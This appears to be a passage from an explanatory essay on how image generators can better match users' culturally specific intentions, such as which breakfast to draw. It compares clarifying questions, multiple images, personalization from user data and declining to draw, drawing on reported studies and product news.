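In the first step, redaction, a language model splits a description into 20 to 45 details, each with an importance weight and a yes-or-no check. The system hides up to 15 of them, favouring the important ones, and turns the rest into an ordinary request. One request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole and two birds on a nearby light pole, but leaves out eight details, including the horse and buggy painted on the sign.

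The assistant then questions a simulated user, played by another language model that has the full description. Its instructions are to answer only what the assistant asks and to volunteer nothing. After the last answer, the assistant writes a complete description for the image generator, and a judge checks it for the hidden details. The reward is

reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

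The assistant goes through the same request 32 times, and training reinforces what it did in the conversations that scored above average. If the average conversation recovers four of eight details, one that recovers six scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 above average, and the assistant becomes more likely to ask questions like the ones it asked in that conversation.

When allowed one question per hidden detail on 78 new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore didn't make the assistant better at guessing, and nearly all of the improvement came from what it asked.

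Some of the gain came from broader questions. In an audit of the simulated user's answers, 31% revealed two or more hidden details. But only 1% of the revealed details were ones the assistant hadn't asked about in any form, so the gain didn't come simply from the simulated user volunteering information.

The reward depends on what people mentioned when they described the photographs. If they left out a detail because it seemed too normal to mention, the system can't hide it, and the assistant gets no reward for asking about it. The simulated user also states no preference about anything the description omits. These descriptions are unusually detailed, which reduces the problem, but an assistant trained on descriptions from one country could still learn not to ask about things that seem obvious only there.

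### The test with 76 people

To test whether the training carried over to real conversations, the researchers ran 456 sessions with 76 participants. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 of the assistant's questions, stopping when they chose. The generator then drew a single picture. Each participant did three sessions with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one.

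| Average per session | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt, using cosine similarity. The trained assistant roughly doubled the gain with fewer questions and in less time. Both gains are small in absolute terms, perhaps partly because the first prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words. A short prompt like "a breakfast plate" leaves far more for the assistant to ask about.

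Participants answered fewer questions but read and wrote more. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones, such as what the background should include, and people replied in fuller sentences. All the participants were native English speakers, and someone writing in a second language could easily find three open questions harder than five short ones.

The study's main gap, for the question of culture, is that participants copied a picture they could see throughout the session. The task tested whether people can pass on details in front of them and did not draw on their own expectations. Someone from Chennai and someone from Chicago copying the same photograph of bacon and eggs will give the same answers, whatever they usually eat for breakfast.

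No published study appears to have tested clarifying questions on users from several cultures. The people who checked TIED's images lived in the United States. Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users of image generators, all in North America and fluent in English. Of these, 91% said that clarifying questions could help or were likely to help them, but they were judging a description of the feature and hadn't used it.

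Such a study would be most useful if it measured how often people in each group find the answer they want among the options. A system could ask everyone the same question and still offer a suitable answer to 95% of Americans but only 20% of Nigerians. An average satisfaction score would hide this gap if most participants were American.

### Questions people don't want to answer

People may get tired of answering questions. In the test with 76 people, the median participant stopped after three answers, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for close matches. Someone making a picture for a birthday invitation may not have the patience to answer even one.

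A system should ask a question only when the expected improvement to the picture outweighs the burden on the user, which usually means asking very few. For example, once it knows that the user wants idli, it might ask about the tablecloth. If the right tablecloth would add only 0.05 to the picture's value, and the burden of answering is 0.1 on the same scale, the question isn't worth asking.

The effort of answering also depends on the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of assistants for software engineering, points out that a question has little practical value if the user can't answer it, however important the missing information is. Vague questions such as "Can you provide more details?" are easy to answer but don't help much. For pictures, a question about focal length could be too hard for the user to answer, and "What style would you like?" would be too vague to be very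 useful. "Which breakfast?" avoids both problems, since everyone knows what they eat.

Questions can be even easier to answer when the options are pictures. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Someone who asks for "an app icon for hiking" sees pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and clicks on one or types an alternative. The system shows an editable list of what it has learned and picks each new question to reduce its remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In a study with 128 people who brought their own tasks, participants rated the results 19.8% closer to what they had intended than the results of prompts they wrote by hand, with no increase in workload.

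Picture options would suit people who can't say why an image looks wrong, like the Swiss participant in Kiden and colleagues' workshops. They might also reduce the disadvantage of writing in a second language. But the generator has to draw the options, and if it can't draw adalu, the picture labelled adalu will mislead people who know the dish.

Fatigue also raises an issue of fairness. Users whom the default already suits gain nothing from answering a question, and may resent being asked. But without the question, other users have to do more than click an option to get the right picture.

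### Stopping too early

A system that decides when it knows enough may stop asking questions too soon. Pranav M R and colleagues tested this by letting a trained assistant ask up to two questions per hidden detail and choose when to finish. With patient simulated users, it asked 1.9 fewer questions on average than when it had to ask one per detail. Recovery of the hidden details fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across this assistant and a second version trained on users who might lose patience.

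This may be a fault of the training rather than of asking in general. Both versions were trained with a set number of questions, so neither had learned when to stop asking. In the test with people, the participants decided when to stop.

Users can also stop too early, so the order of the questions matters. The researchers had hoped that training with impatient simulated users would teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it didn't clearly do so. With impatient users, the version trained on them recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. A developer who cares about culture may have to put the question about cuisine first by hand.

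This is less of a problem for breakfast than it looks from the percentages, because the experiments counted every hidden detail equally. To a user who wanted idli and got eggs, the food matters more than the tablecloth, so one good question about the food could be enough.

### Users who don't know what they want

Users may not already have an answer to a clarifying question. If they can't say so, the question could lead them to invent details, as the blank to fill in may have done in Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman's experiments. The system would then draw the invented details, and everyone would count them as part of what the user meant.

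An option such as "no preference" or "you choose" deals with the simplest cases and, unlike a default, separates people who don't care about a detail from those who do. Eggs are reasonable if a user leaves the cuisine to the system, but if the same user picks idli from a list, the answer shows a preference that wasn't in the prompt.

Preferences that people discover along the way are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues found that picture options helped people recognise preferences they hadn't been able to put into words. They count this as a benefit, and for somebody designing a logo it probably is. But the options also shape the preference. A person with nothing definite in mind who sees eggs, pancakes and cereal will form a preference for one of them, and may honestly report afterwards that the picture matched what they intended.

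*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such reports. In the study, 180 native English speakers used a text assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before they got its recommendations. Some of the recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement.

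People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake about a topic that a question had covered. For example, after being asked who should install the lock, they might miss that the installation date was too late.

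If pictures have the same effect, a user who has just chosen "Indonesian" might accept the banana leaf without much thought, and ratings of how well a picture matches the user's intention may rise simply because the system asked. The effect could be weaker for pictures, which people can check at a glance. Part of Wen and colleagues' 19.8% could come from this effect, although their system also did better on benchmarks with known targets, where a user's feelings can't affect the score.

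### Ask first or draw first

According to Zheng and colleagues, assistants increasingly ask questions before answering. Their examples are OpenAI's deep research tool, which writes long reports, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Neither example shows how often current products ask before drawing a picture.

*SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's general rule that its assistants should normally attempt a task without asking questions first, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious, the request is completely unclear, or the assistant can't reasonably do the task without more information. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and that it may be better to state an assumption the user can correct. A picture of the wrong breakfast is easy to replace, so a system following this rule would probably draw the eggs and mention that the user can ask for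 something else.

The breakfast example shows when that policy beats asking. Suppose the system draws eggs and says so, and everyone who wanted something else corrects it, which lowers their score by c. The average score is then 1 − 0.6c, while asking a question that offers all four breakfasts gives 0.90. Drawing first is better if c is less than about 0.17, which is plausible if the new picture takes a few seconds and the user only has to type "idli".

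With c at 0.15, the policy scores 0.91 on average, slightly better than asking, but only the eggs group benefits. Its score rises from 0.9 to 1, while the other three groups fall from 0.9 to 0.85. The calculation also assumes that the system states its assumption openly and that everybody who wanted something else corrects it. Those who give up after the first picture get 0.

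## Offering several images or using what is known about the user

Many image services return four pictures for each prompt, so a user who wants idli may find it among them without answering a question. How often that happens depends on how the system chooses the four pictures.

### Four chances at breakfast

If a generator draws each picture independently, and a share q of its pictures show a certain dish, the chance that at least one of n pictures shows it is

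1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Idli, with a share of 15%, has a 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48% chance of appearing in at least one of four pictures. The table compares several ways of choosing the four pictures for the same invented groups of users.

| How the system draws four pictures (invented example) | Eggs group | Rice group | Flatbread group | Idli group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eggs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
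| In proportion to the users' shares | 87% | 68% | 59% | 48% | 71% |
| From narrowed shares (70, 17, 9 and 4%) | 99% | 53% | 31% | 14% | 61% |
| Each dish equally likely every time | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One picture of each dish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One picture drawn in proportion to the shares gave an overall match of only 28.5%, so three more pictures help a great deal. They help much less when training or guidance has narrowed the generator's output. With the narrowed shares, a user who wants idli would need 19 pictures for an even chance of seeing it.

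The last two rows treat the four dishes equally, but independent draws often repeat a dish. Four draws produce one picture of each dish only 9% of the time. A system that plans the whole set avoids repeats, but it needs a list of dishes to plan from. Even in the last row, which covers all four dishes, anyone who meant a fifth breakfast, such as adalu, gets no picture of it. If a developer chooses the four dishes that satisfy the most users, the images cover the four most popular breakfasts instead of only the first, but users who meant any other breakfast are as badly off as before.

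### Writing several prompts instead of one

A language model can vary the images by rewriting the prompt in several ways. In *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation*, Datta, Ku and colleagues (2023) trained a model that turns a short request into several longer prompts, each of which produces a different picture. People who compared the results found these pictures more varied and more attractive than those from baseline methods.

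This is close to the hidden prompt revision in commercial products, except that the user sees several guesses side by side instead of one. A language model still makes the guesses, though. If it adds bacon and eggs to 90% of its revisions, four independent revisions will all contain them 66% of the time.

*POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies what a generator keeps the same, then tries to vary it. The system generates ten pictures from the user's prompt and searches for words that closely match the batch, using CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits a picture. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the search found words such as "experienced", "beard" and "apostle", because the generator kept drawing a bearded old man. GPT-4o then wrote new prompts that replaced these details, for example with a young male sculptor or an elderly Asian woman.

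A filter decides which of the new prompts to keep. With s for CLIP's similarity score, it calculates

score = s(original prompt, new picture) − s(shared words, new picture) + 0.1 × s(original prompt, new prompt)

A picture scores well if it matches the original prompt but not what the generator usually produces. Suppose the shared words for "a breakfast plate" are "bacon eggs toast". A picture of idli might score 0.26 − 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.19, ahead of pancakes at 0.15. But if CLIP doesn't associate idli with breakfast, the first number might be 0.16. The score would then fall to 0.09, behind pancakes. (These scores are invented.) The filter could therefore discard the pictures that would widen the set most.

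Han and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 photo captions. They scored how much the pictures for each prompt differed from each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system raised the average from 0.24 to 0.48. A version that skipped the search for shared features reached 0.41, so most of the gain came from having a language model rewrite the prompt.

They then recruited 28 people from US college campuses, who worked on an advertisement for coffee machines, a tourist poster, a video game character or the interior of a flat. On a seven-point scale, participants rated pairs of POET's pictures about two to three points more different than pairs from the unmodified generator. When they wrote prompts themselves, they were 0.6 points more satisfied with POET's pictures. They also needed 0.9 fewer rounds of prompting to get a satisfactory result, though that difference could be due to chance.

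In the last part of the study, both systems learned from the prompts people wrote and the pictures they liked and disliked. POET took 1.35 fewer rounds than the other system and raised satisfaction by 0.65 points. Because both did this learning, the comparison shows the benefit of widening the set of images but doesn't show whether learning about the user helped.

The tasks also favoured variety, since the advertisement had to show "a range of users" and the poster had to attract "a variety of visitors". Someone who wants a picture of their own breakfast needs only one correct image. Even in these tasks, some participants preferred the conventional choice, such as a male superhero or a Western minimalist flat.

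### Letting the user choose what varies

Pictures can differ in ways that don't matter to the user. For example, four pictures of eggs on different tables and in different light are useless to someone who wants idli.

*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users decide what should vary between pictures. A user who finds too little variety in the first pictures types a feature, such as "cuisine". A language model suggests values for it, CLIP sorts the existing pictures by value, and a bar chart shows how many pictures have each value. The user can edit the values and move sliders to set their proportions. For each new picture, the system picks a value at random, weighted by those proportions, and adds it to the prompt.

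Because the picking is random, a balanced setting for four cuisines gives the same odds as the "equally likely" row in the breakfast table. Each user has a 68% chance of a match with four pictures and a 94% chance with ten.

In one study, 20 people generated pictures of doctors, birds or cars. A measure of how widely the pictures were spread was 0.65 with Varif.ai and 0.45 with prompt editing alone. Participants also took longer with Varif.ai, 10.2 minutes compared with 6.3. Michelessa and colleagues count the extra time as engagement, which makes sense for an illustrator looking for ideas, but it is extra work for someone who wants one picture of breakfast.

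The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write diverse prompts without user input. Its pictures were more varied overall than those of most participants, but Varif.ai generally spread its pictures more evenly on the three features that participants had most often chosen to vary. This was partly because Varif.ai had been told to balance those features and GPT-4o had not. Still, the result shows that a high score for variety doesn't guarantee variety in what people care about.

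User control doesn't remove the language model's assumptions either. When the task didn't dictate exact values, participants kept 86% of the ones the model suggested. If the model suggested American, French, Italian and Japanese for "cuisine", most users would probably accept the list, and Nigerian food would appear only for those who thought to add it.

### Guessing from where the user is

Some participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops suggested that a generator should take account of who is asking and where they are. In terms of the breakfast example, a location changes the shares:

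updated share ∝ original share × how common the location is in that group

Suppose a request comes from Chennai, and people in the idli group are 20 times as likely to be there as people in any other group. Idli's weight rises from 0.15 to 3.0, while the other three groups keep a combined weight of 0.85, so idli's share becomes 3.0 / 3.85, or 78%. Drawing eggs for everyone in Chennai would satisfy only 10% of users there. Drawing idli would satisfy 78%, but the other 22% would get the wrong breakfast every time.

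That calculation assumes that the system has information about what people eat in Chennai and uses it. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this. The test involves only text, but it is relevant because many image products use language models to rewrite prompts.

The researchers gave six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four possible answers, each from a different one of 12 countries or regions. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options were eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The researchers did not tell the models which place each food came from.

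With no information about the user, the British answer received 18% of the choices and the American answer 17%, after adjusting for how often each place appeared among the options. An even split would give each place 8%. The Ethiopian and northern Nigerian answers received 3% each.

When the prompt stated the user's location, the models picked the local answer 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the prompt also said that the user wanted a "locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice", the range rose to between 50% and 66%. Stating the location clearly helps, but even with both cues the models often chose another place's answer.

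Arora and colleagues conclude that these cues widen the gap between well-represented cultures and the rest. Their measure of the gap rises from an average of 0.11 without a location to 0.17 with both cues, but the two figures don't appear to be on the same scale. The 0.11 compares shares of choices spread over 12 places, while the 0.17 matches the published results only if it is a difference between success rates. The table puts both on one scale, using estimates calculated from the published averages.

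| How often the models picked a place's own answer when it was an option | No location | User located there and wanting a local choice |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, China, South Korea | about 41% | about 65% |
| Ethiopia, northern Nigeria, Assam | about 11% | about 48% |

On this scale, the gap shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 17. The cues seem to help the neglected places more, though users there still get worse results.

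The success rates may also understate how well the models perform. A model that knows the user is in the United Kingdom could reasonably choose porridge, but the test would count this as a failure because it assigned porridge to West Java. Many foods belong to more than one place, so some of the apparent errors are probably good answers.

In a further test, the researchers gave the models a fact about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java, but didn't say where the user was. The choices hardly changed. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence of a deeply rooted preference for British and American answers. But the choices may have stayed much the same because the facts described all four breakfasts without indicating whose the user meant. Either way, training a system on more cuisines won't give it the information it needs to choose which one to draw.

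A good result on this test wouldn't guarantee a good picture. The models only had to pick a word from a list, whereas an image system would have to choose the dish without a list and then draw it correctly.

### What Google's Gemini does with personal data

Google's Gemini can use much more personal information to guess what a user wants. Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana may be about to feel* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google began letting paying subscribers in the United States connect their accounts to its image generator, Nano Banana 2, which allowed Gemini to use labelled photos of them and their families.

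In June, Google made Gemini's personalized image creation free for eligible US users. According to *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026), Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search so that a short prompt such as "design my dream house" reflects the user's taste and lifestyle. 9to5Google's *Gemini app using Personal Intelligence, Photos for tailored Nano Banana generation* adds that it uses earlier chats to "fill in the blanks".

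These are the details that a short prompt leaves out. Someone with many photos of idli might well get idli when they ask for "my usual breakfast". But Google doesn't say in its announcement whether the data also affect an impersonal prompt such as "a breakfast plate", and it gives no figures on how much better the pictures match what people meant.

The feature is optional, and users can change the connections in their settings. Engadget's *Gemini can now draw on your Google data to personalize the images* explains how users can see which photos Gemini used and correct a wrong result. They can therefore check Gemini's guess more easily than a hidden prompt revision.

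Google started in the United States, the country that the default pictures already seem to suit best. Migrants and minorities there could still benefit, but users in Lagos or Yangon, who have the most to gain, could not use the free version when it launched.

### The person and the picture

A correct guess about a person can still lead to the wrong picture. A designer in Seoul making a menu for an American diner may type "a breakfast plate" and want bacon and eggs. The designer's location, language and photos all point to Korean food, and the more weight the system gives them, the less likely it is to draw bacon and eggs. A teacher preparing a lesson about another country has the same problem.

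Location is also misleading when people's habits come from somewhere else. A Nigerian family in Manchester may eat different food at home from their neighbours. In a household with one Japanese parent and one Mexican parent, "our family breakfast" could mean either cuisine or a mixture, and a shared account makes it harder to tell which. Even someone who has never moved may belong to a minority whose food differs from the national dish. Knowing that a user was in Canada would not help a system serve the man of Asian descent who saw nobody like himself in pictures of "a person from Canada".

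A user's past choices are often better evidence of what they want than a label such as "Indian". If someone has twice corrected eggs to idli, the system can use those corrections without knowing the user's nationality. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, by Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, describes a similar agent that improves a set of pictures over several rounds, using models of what people prefer and which pictures they choose. The researchers found several types of user preference in their data, so the system can learn from the way people choose instead of relying on such a label.

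Past choices have limits too. A new user has no history, and a picture someone made for a client is weak evidence of their own taste. A system that learns too quickly could also replace the general default with a personal one, showing idli to someone who asked for it last week but wants pancakes today.

All of these methods need personal data, but a rough location reveals much less than an inbox, and a remembered correction reveals only what the user has already told the system. Even so, inferring what someone eats can come close to inferring their ethnicity or religion, and some users would rather type "idli" than have a company make that inference.

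### Saying "I can't draw that"

A system that correctly identifies what a user wants may still be unable to draw it. Workshop participants proposed that the system tell the user when this happens. For example, if it couldn't depict the Somali flatbread canjeero, it would display a message saying so instead of drawing a different bread.

An honest message would help people who can't spot the mistake. A Somali user would notice that the flatbread was wrong, but a schoolbook editor in Norway might print the image. The message would also save users from rewording a prompt when no wording will work.

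To do this, the system has to detect when it is likely to get a prompt wrong. The generator that drew a bank for "banku", a Ghanaian dish, gave no sign that it had failed to recognise the name. Developers could flag names that are rare in their training captions, but a dish may have several spellings, and a common name doesn't guarantee accurate pictures.

There is also a question of how cautious to be. Count a correct picture as 1, no picture as 0 and a wrong picture as −w. If the generator is right with probability p, drawing is better than declining when

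w < p / (1 − p)

DALL-E 3 draws named dishes correctly 83% of the time for the United States and 16% of the time for Nigeria. At those rates, drawing an American dish is worthwhile if a wrong picture does less than 4.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For Nigerian dishes, the limit is 0.19 times. If a wrong picture does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should draw American dishes and decline Nigerian ones. Applying this rule to everyone would give Nigerian users most of the refusals.

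Refusing would at least make the system's failures clear, and developers could count the refusals to see where they need better data, but users would still have no picture. A polite refusal might have saved time for the workshop participant who wanted accurate Rohingya images, but it would also have confirmed that the systems left out his culture. A system that drew what it could, marked the doubtful parts and let him supply a photograph might have served him better.

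One participant suggested that a generator should also refuse if a small community does not want companies to use its information for training. The generator would say that it is "not allowed to generate anything about this community". Better training data would not make this refusal unnecessary, because it depends on the community's permission. Other participants also worried that companies would take cultural knowledge from communities, and that the communities would then lose control of it.

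Respecting such a wish means deciding who can speak for a community. The evaluators from Nigeria couldn't agree on whether one picture was demeaning, and members of a small community may disagree just as strongly about whether to appear at all. An elder might object to pictures of a ceremony while a young artist wants to make them. Blocking every prompt that names the community would also stop harmless requests, some of which Gemini wrongly refused in early 2024. A rule about particular ceremonies or sacred objects would be easier to justify, as long as the community helped write it and could change it.

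### How the remedies compare with asking

The table sets these remedies beside a clarifying question.

| Remedy | Effort for the user | Personal data needed | Risk of stereotype | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | Reading and answering | Only the answer | Low if the options are dishes, higher if they are countries | People whose answer isn't listed, or who give up |
| Showing several images | Looking and choosing | None | Moderate, because clichés make pictures look different | Anyone whose breakfast isn't in the set |
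| Guessing from user data | None if the guess is right, a correction if it is wrong | Location, past choices, or photos and emails | High if a place stands in for a person | Migrants, mixed families, and people making pictures for others |
| Declining to draw | Finding the picture elsewhere | None | None, because there is no picture | People from cultures the system knows least about |

Asking works best when one detail matters far more than the rest and the user can name it easily. Asking about the picture also avoids the problem with the designer in Seoul, who can answer "American". No other remedy gets such a direct statement of what the user wants while requiring so little personal information.

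People who can't describe what they want, or haven't decided, may do better with several images. A set can also satisfy an expectation that no single picture could meet, such as the Indian city dweller's hope of seeing one or two people like himself among the villagers. But a system may use national clichés to make the pictures look different, adding cherry blossom to the Japanese breakfast and cut-paper decorations to the Mexican one. A set of ordinary home breakfasts would avoid this.

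Guessing is most attractive for people who make many pictures, because it spares them the same question every time. Asking about all four breakfasts scored 0.90, so a guess that users can't correct has to be right more than 90% of the time to beat it. If users correct every wrong guess, and each correction lowers that picture's score by 0.15, a guess that is right only 60% of the time scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.94. But the same users may have to make the same correction every time unless the system remembers it.

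Declining makes most sense when a community has asked not to appear, since none of the other remedies would respect that request. It is also reasonable when the user needs an accurate picture, as the schoolbook editor does, and the system has good evidence that it can't provide one. If the system declined whenever a culture was unfamiliar, many people would get no image at all.

A developer can also combine the remedies so that a wrong guess does less damage. For example, a system could use a rough location only to decide which four breakfasts to show. In Chennai, it might draw idli, dosa, pongal and a plate of eggs. Someone there designing an American menu would still see the eggs, and a user who wanted something else could type it.
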